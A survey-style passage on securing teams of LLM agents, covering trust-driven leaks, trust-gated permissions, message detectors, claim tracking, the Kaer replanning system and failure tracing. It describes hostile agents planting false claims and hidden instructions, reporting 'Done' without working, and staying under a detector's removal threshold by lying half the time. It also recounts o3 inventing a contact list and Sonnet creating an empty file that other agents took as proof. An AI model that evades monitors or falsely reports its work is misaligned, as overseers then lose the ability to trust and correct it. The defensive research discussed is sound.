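The permissions in a token stay the same however well an agent has behaved, even though an agent with a long record of good work could presumably handle more. But Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that when agents trust one another more, they complete more tasks and also reveal more information than they should. They call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox.

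The test covered 19 scenarios and 1,488 conversations. In each, one agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help. To illustrate the idea, the researchers describe a project manager's agent that needs the total cost of a team's salaries, but the other agent may also hand over each person's name, pay and home address. The researchers set the level of trust with statements such as "you trust Jay very much". The table shows how often the agent holding the information revealed too much when the conversations ran on the AgentScope framework.

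| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

All four models revealed more as trust rose. Urgent or unexpected requests produced more leaks (41%) than impersonation attempts (20%), perhaps because the impersonation was easier to recognise.

The evidence that trust improves results is much weaker. The paper says Llama completed more tasks, but the success rates it gives, 5%, 22% and 71%, are the same as its leak rates, and the chart it refers to shows leaks. Task success and leaks are also hard to separate in some scenarios. In one, an employee needs a door code to help save gold from a burning warehouse. Sharing the code counts as a leak, but it also lets the employee help, and a manager who trusts that employee might well share it. Chen's escape room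 provides better evidence that trust can be useful, since agents there saved coins by checking reliable teammates less.

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. The first split each secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. With high trust, this reduced the leak rate from 71% to 38% for Llama and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek. The second added a guardian agent that checked messages before they went out, and it worked about as well. With low trust, splitting secrets raised the measured leak rate, from 5% to 15% for Llama. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages, which their strict measure counted as slight leaks.

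Telling an agent to be distrustful did not prevent leaks either. With low trust, DeepSeek still revealed too much 12% of the time on AgentScope and 38% on AutoGen, another framework. Withholding the salaries from an agent prevents it from revealing them, whatever its instructions.

### Permissions that follow a trust score

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that permissions should rise and fall with trust, and that software should calculate this trust from evidence. The system scores each agent on five things: whether its claims are accurate, whether it cooperates, whether it keeps to its role, how it deals with others and whether it follows the organisation's rules. Each is a beta score with a forgetting factor, and failures can count for more than successes. A low score also lowers the scores that depend on it, so an agent that makes false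 claims gets less credit for being cooperative.

The system then combines the five scores in a way that gives most influence to the lowest. With the setting used in the paper's simulation, the formula is

combined trust = 1 / ⁶√(*w*₁/*T*₁⁶ + *w*₂/*T*₂⁶ + … + *w*₅/*T*₅⁶)

where each *T* is a score and each *w* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. An agent has a permission only while its combined trust is above a threshold for that permission, and any scores that are essential to it are above thresholds of their own. The system recalculates this after every step.

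Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent can't make up for a very low score by doing well on the others. Every term under the root is positive, so their sum is at least *w*₁/*T*₁⁶. This means that

combined trust ≤ *T*₁ / ⁶√*w*₁

If all five weights are 0.2, combined trust is at most 1.31 times the accuracy score. An agent whose accuracy score has fallen to 0.125 therefore has a combined trust of no more than 0.16, however cooperatively it behaves. A system that measured only cooperative behaviour would let the agent keep all its permissions.

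The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Some check gives a noisy but informative signal for each of the five scores.
- The designer knows which scores depend on which others.
- Whoever deploys the system sets suitable thresholds.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The proof begins with an accuracy score that has already fallen, so it does not cover errors that the checks miss. In the purchasing team, someone would have to compare the researcher's claims with suppliers' websites often enough to notice a drop in accuracy.

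The test used one simulated agent and no language model. The agent passed about 90% of its checks until step 80, when its accuracy fell to 30% but it stayed cooperative. The system withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. That might be soon enough if each step is an $80 order, but a single laptop order could cost the firm $176,000.

Revoking permissions this quickly may also have harmed honest agents. With the simulation's settings, an agent that passes 90% of its checks has an accuracy score of about 0.75. Three steps of the attack would typically lower this to about 0.68, which would reduce the combined score by at most the same proportion. Since the combined score fell below the threshold of 0.55 so quickly, it was probably only about 0.6 before the attack. An honest agent will sometimes fail two accuracy checks in a row, which would lower the score by as much as those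 three steps. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents lost permissions.

### The case for fixed limits

A fixed limit works even when nobody has noticed anything wrong. The buying agent can't place a $500 order with its $80 token, however many good orders it has placed before. Permissions that grow with trust would reward an agent for building up a good record in order to cheat later. A hidden instruction can also turn a reliable agent hostile in one step, and the attacker would then get the wider permissions the agent's record had earned.

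Fixed limits require someone to decide in advance what each job needs. A limit that is too tight will stop useful work or send the agent back to the manager for approval. If the agent asks too often, the manager may start approving requests without reading them.

The firm could combine the two approaches by letting trust reduce permissions but never raise them above a fixed limit. If the buying agent's score falls, the software stops issuing it new tokens and the old ones soon expire, so a false alarm delays an order for printer paper. The limit stays at $80 until the manager changes it, even if the score rises, so a hostile agent with a perfect record still can't buy laptops.

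## How can spreading faults be caught and traced?

Fixed limits could stop the purchasing team from ordering laptops from supplier C, but they would not catch the misread warranty. The team needs a way to detect the false claim before the orchestrator acts on it. Researchers have built defences that examine the messages, how a model processes them, the pattern of answers across a team, individual claims, and the orchestrator's plan.

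### Agents that check other agents

The simplest defence is to ask language models to do the checking. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (2024), an early version of their comparison of hierarchies and chains. In the first, "Challenger", every agent's instructions let it dispute the messages it receives. The second, "Inspector", adds an agent that reads messages on their way between agents and corrects them. They added these defences to one chain and one flat team, each with an agent that introduced errors. At best, the defences recovered 87.9% of the performance lost to the errors.

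A later comparison in *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) was much less encouraging. It tested both defences in debates among four GPT-4o agents, one of them sabotaged. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 70.2% with no defence to 45.2% with challengers and 38.6% with an inspector. On maths problems, challengers raised accuracy from 45.2% to 49.3%, and the inspector made almost no difference. The inspector was also slow. In a similar test with GPT-3.5, it increased the time for a maths problem from 40 seconds to 130.

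Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to make these two perform well. But the result is consistent with the earlier debate experiment in which an agent that listed unsupported claims never raised accuracy. An inspector that reads only the researcher's message has no more evidence about supplier A's warranty than the analyst does.

### Reading a model's attention

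When a language model produces its next word, it gives every earlier word a weight that controls how much that word affects the result. These weights are called attention, and a model calculates many sets of them at once, in parts called heads. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, used them to detect unreliable messages:

1. They collected over 20,000 messages. Some were sound, and each of the others had exactly one fault: it was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
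2. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each message and recorded how much attention each of its 32 heads paid to it.
3. They trained six simple statistical models, one per fault, to estimate from these 32 numbers how likely a message was to have that fault.
4. While a team works, a separate copy of Llama reads every message. If any of the six estimates is above its threshold, the system drops the message.

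The agents themselves can run on any model, because only the copy of Llama has to reveal its attention weights.

In tests with several kinds of attack, the system caught 77% to 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of clean ones. Asking a model directly to rate each message caught only 50% to 68% and took nearly 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.41 seconds for the attention method. One attack rewrote messages so that the team would refuse to do its task. In a mesh of agents answering physics questions, the system reduced this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%.

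The method was weakest on factual errors. Tested on its own, the statistical model for false claims wrongly flagged a third of the messages that had no factual error. He and colleagues therefore sent uncertain cases to another model with access to Google Search. The message "Supplier A's price includes a three-year warranty" is clear, relevant and well written, so it would probably pass the other five tests, and catching it would depend on that search.

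The system also keeps a record of each agent. If it flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 questions, it removes the agent. In the tests, this rule removed every compromised agent and no honest ones. But an agent could avoid removal by lying only half the time. If the system catches 85% of lies and flags 8% of honest messages, it would flag about 47% of that agent's messages, well below the threshold. He and colleagues argue that their system would also expose an agent that behaves well at first and attacks later, but they did not test this.

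### Looking for unusual patterns

GUARDIAN looks for agents whose answers don't fit with the rest of the team's. After each round of a debate, it turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and records which agents read it. A neural network compresses this data and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild typical answers well, so a large error suggests an unusual answer. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest error score, and the others continue the debate.

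With one of four GPT-4o agents sabotaged, teams using GUARDIAN solved 72.1% of maths problems, compared with 45.2% in an ordinary debate. However, DyLAN, a way of organising teams with no special defence, reached 70.3%, so very little of the gain required a detector. GUARDIAN needed little computation, and on two of three sets of questions it was faster than an ordinary debate because fewer agents remained.

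Between 8% and 31% of the method's removals were mistakes, depending on the questions and the type of fault. On maths problems with no attacker, accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, although Zhou and colleagues describe the method's performance as consistent across team sizes.

More seriously, an unusual answer may be right. In the hidden-profile experiments, the agent with the decisive fact disagreed with all the others, and a pattern detector might have removed it. The detector also would not help once the purchasing team had reached a false consensus, because three agents agreeing about supplier A's warranty would look normal.

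### The problem of false alarms

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 1% of messages are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. Harmless messages are so much more common that even the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the hostile ones. With rates closer to those of the attention method, 85% and 8%, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

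This problem can be easy to miss in experiments because they contain so many attacks. If one of four agents is hostile and all four send equally many messages, 25% of messages are hostile, and 86% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct. In a company where attacks are rare, a far smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Whether the alarms are still useful depends on how the system handles flagged messages. Deleting them all would disrupt honest work. With an 8% false-alarm rate, a job that needs ten messages has a 57% chance of losing at least one. The attention method raised error rates on clean questions by only 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, but in those tests several agents were working on the same question. The purchasing team has only one researcher, so a lost message might leave the analyst with no prices.

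Investigating alarms can be worthwhile even when most are false. If each investigation costs $20, the 590 alarms cost $11,800, or about $124 for every hostile message found. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth its price, this is well worth paying if a hostile message could cause a $176,000 order. A second detector could also screen the alarms first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the messages flagged by both detectors would be hostile, and the pair would still catch 90% of all hostile messages. The benefit would be smaller if the detectors were built on similar models, because they would probably make some of the same mistakes.

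Whenever agents act faster than the people responsible for them can check, those people get more alarms than they can review. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation".

### Checking one claim at a time

Most of these detectors judge a whole message or a whole agent, but a message may contain nine true claims and one false one. Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that sits between agents and checks each claim separately, without changing who talks to whom. It keeps a record, called a lineage graph, of every claim, where it came from, and which other claims support or contradict it. Each message goes through these steps:

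1. **Split.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, breaks the message into claims that each make one statement.
2. **Compare.** A much smaller model compares each claim with those that the layer has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them is green, one that contradicts them is red, and any other is yellow.
3. **Decide on the yellow claims.** In Speed mode, the layer passes them on with a label saying that they are uncertain. In Balanced mode, it checks those that come from hubs, where an error would spread furthest. In Strict mode, it checks them all against a knowledge base, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claims that pass become green, and claims that fail become red.
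4. **Release or return.** If any claim is red, the layer holds back the whole message. It returns it to the sender with the evidence against the red claims and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes the red claims and releases the rest.

Suppose the researcher reports that supplier C charges $880 and is pre-approved. If the layer has already confirmed the firm's list of approved suppliers, it marks the pre-approval claim red and sends the message back. The claim about supplier A's warranty is harder to check because nothing in the record supports or contradicts it. In speed mode, the layer would pass the claim on as uncertain. In strict mode, it would look the claim up, which would help only if the knowledge base contained supplier A's current terms.

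#### Results and costs

Xie and colleagues tested three teams of agents, built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and planted one false claim in each run. They compared their layer with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces any that seem unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks each handoff between agents against a set of rules. The table shows averages across all the tests. The last two columns cover only runs that produced a usable result without the false claim.

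| Defence | No false claim in the result | Usable, with no false claim | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tracking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

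AGrail and the control-flow guard usually kept the false claim out, but they rarely left the team with a usable result. Claim tracking did much better, probably because it could remove one claim and let the rest of the message through.

The averages include plain false claims, which rarely reach the final result anyway. For claims presented as company policy or a security fix, Speed mode kept the claim out in about 86% of runs, compared with 6% for self-reflection. Performance also varied between teams. In LangGraph, Speed mode stopped 58.3% of the claims presented as policy, and all three modes stopped 76.7% of the false security fixes, so additional checking did not help with those fixes.

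The protection greatly increases token use. In a separate test without any defence, teams used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. Speed mode uses roughly three times as many tokens, and Strict mode about eight times as many. Going from Balanced to Strict nearly doubles token use for a gain of one or two percentage points, so Strict mode makes sense only where a single error would have very serious consequences.

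Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the Strict version to see which mattered. Without the step that blocks and returns messages, the false claim stayed out of the final result in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The layer still used 34,991 tokens and found problems, but this made almost no difference because the messages went through anyway.

In the earlier epidemic model, claim tracking mainly lowers β, the chance that a claim passes along one link in one round. In an AutoGen mesh, Speed mode reduced the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that ended up with the claim fell from 76% to 17%. But the fitted δ, the chance that an agent drops the claim, is zero. With four agents, β times the spectral radius is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is still above δ, so under the model the claim would keep spreading, only more slowly. Slowing the spread may be enough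 for a short job, but an agent that runs for months would also need a way to remove old errors.

In practice, a firm might also have no reliable source for the knowledge base, which the researchers built themselves. If the layer ever confirmed a false claim, it would treat true claims that contradicted that claim as errors and send them back.

### Replanning when an agent fails

When an agent can't finish its part of a job, the orchestrator has to change the plan, and it usually relies on that agent's explanation of what went wrong. A hostile agent can use the explanation to give orders. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, November 2026) prevents this by controlling what a failing agent can say.

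In Kaer, the agent chooses its reason from a fixed list, such as "access denied", "information not found" or "input missing". The model that writes the plan receives this reason but nothing else the agent wrote. It can repair the unfinished part of the plan with seven operations, such as running a step again, giving it to another agent or adding a new step. Ordinary software accepts the new plan only if it stays within the limits on which tools each agent may use and who may receive that agent's output.

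Kaer limits the effect of any agent's claim to have failed, whether or not the claim is honest. It doesn't try to work out which agent is hostile.

The researchers tested it on 14 jobs that require a change of plan, such as collecting prices from a website that limits the number of requests. In 820 further trials, a hostile file-reading agent pursued one of 14 goals, such as deleting data or ending the job early. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Magentic-One has no special defence, and ControlValve sets rules before the job starts about which agents may act and what instructions they may receive.

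| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |
| Kaer, with failures explained in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |

Kaer blocked far more attacks than Magentic-One, but its job completion rate was 27 percentage points lower. Kaer's agents can report that they did not find a figure, but they can't tell the planner that it is on another website. Letting them explain in their own words recovered ten of those points but let through three times as many attacks.

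In the simplest and most successful attack, the hostile agent did no work and reported success with a message such as "Done". This worked against Kaer in 34% of trials but never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Kaer also passes the output of a successful step to the agents that need it, so a hidden instruction can still reach them. In the purchasing team, the line from supplier C would reach other agents this way, because the researcher would report success.

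Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that compares each output with the agent's instructions. If the output fails, the planner again receives only a reason from the fixed list. Against an agent that always reported success, this raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8% without much reduction in the number of ordinary jobs completed. The check can catch an agent that returns "Done" instead of a list of prices, but it may not be able to catch incorrect prices.

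### Work that a computer can check

For some tasks, ordinary software can check whether an answer is right. The largest example so far with a team of agents is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In the run Martin describes, Anthropic gave 1,000 agents the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They could submit their work to a shared collection, where an automatic grader checked it.

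The team finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing it. Anthropic had already produced a full proof in September, with dozens of agents and a researcher working over 11 days. The new team started with 47 results proved in that project, the necessary definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the usual route. It used a third as many output tokens as the September project and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

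With a checker like Lean, the lead agent needn't know which of its 999 helpers are reliable. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take hours of trial and error, and a proof with a mistake in it fails. A hostile helper can't get a faulty proof accepted by using confident language or building up a perfect record, because Lean checks only the proof itself. Errors therefore can't build up from one proof to the next, even in a very large team.

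Some need for trust remains. Lean proves the statement it receives, so people have to check that the statement and its definitions mean what they intended. A helper could also waste time, leave misleading notes in the shared database, or do harm unrelated to the proof. Anthropic kept every agent in a separate sandbox without internet access. One program checked each command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

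Most tasks have no such checker because nobody can state in advance, in a form a computer can test, what makes an answer right. Mallick and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving the correctness of agents' work outside Kaer's main guarantees. Programs are an intermediate case because tests can show that a program works on the examples they cover, but it may still fail on others.

The checks on the laptop order can be divided in a similar way. Software can confirm that 200 × $850 is $170,000, that this is below the limit, and that supplier B is on the approved list. The error began when the researcher misunderstood supplier A's warranty terms, which software can't easily detect. A firm can still save effort by having software check everything it can, leaving people and agents free to examine the rest.

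### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a team of agents fails, its owner needs to find out which agent made the decisive mistake and when. This task is called failure attribution. It is difficult because each agent has its own context, so no single record contains everything, and because the failure often appears many steps after its cause.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who and When benchmark to measure how well software can trace a failure to its source. It contains records of failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2%. An engineer who relied on such methods would often fix the wrong agent.

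Later results look better but are not directly comparable. The 59% from the study of 95 failed runs includes answers that were off by one step, and the model in that study looked for the earliest error rather than the decisive mistake.

Mallick and colleagues list several newer approaches. Some draw a graph of which errors led to which others, and some first narrow the search to one part of the run. Others use counterfactual replay, correcting a suspected step and running the job again from there. If the job then succeeds, that step probably mattered. Replay gives stronger evidence than reading the record, but each test requires another run. Agents also vary from run to run, so the job may succeed or fail for an unrelated reason.

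Good records make the search easier. Xie and colleagues' software can rebuild the history of each claim from a team's old messages, even if the team never used the layer. An investigator could then find the first message containing the false claim, though Xie and colleagues do not report how often this identifies the right agent. In the purchasing team, the search would lead to the researcher's message about supplier A. The firm would also need a copy of the page to find out whether the researcher misread it or the page itself was wrong.

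### The Australian guidance

In August 2026, the Australian government published the report by Reid and colleagues, which recommends controls for organisations that use teams of agents but does not commit the government to any policy. To prevent cascades, the report first suggests asking whether the job needs autonomous agents, since a fixed sequence of steps may be enough.

For jobs that do need several agents, much of the advice concerns handoffs. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass information in forms with set fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks for a flight to Sydney. Given a plain-text request, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, it sees that the departure airport is missing and asks for it.

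A form catches missing information better than wrong information. The researcher would have entered "three years" in the warranty field. If the form also required the exact sentence from supplier A's website, the analyst could have found the error in seconds.

To limit cascades, the report also recommends comparing the final result with the user's original request, checking intermediate results for anything implausible, and saving copies of the work so the team can return to an earlier state. Saving copies may help less than it seems, since going back would often not have been enough in the study of 95 failed runs. To prevent false consensus, agents should give their first answers without seeing anyone else's, and they should speak in varying order.

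The report recommends tracing faults by recording what each agent received in a message and what it concluded from it. It also suggests labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence. In the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing that Sonnet had created the file without any source might have ended the search much sooner. The report also recommends using a mix of models, but this error spread among agents that already came from several companies.

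Who runs the other agents determines which of these controls a firm can use. Reid and colleagues distinguish teams that one organisation governs, shared systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The purchasing firm can record and restore everything its own four agents do. Once supplier B's sales agent joins the conversation, the firm can keep the messages it receives, but it needs the supplier's agreement to find out what that agent read or to undo its work. On the open internet, the firm may not know whom to ask for such agreement.
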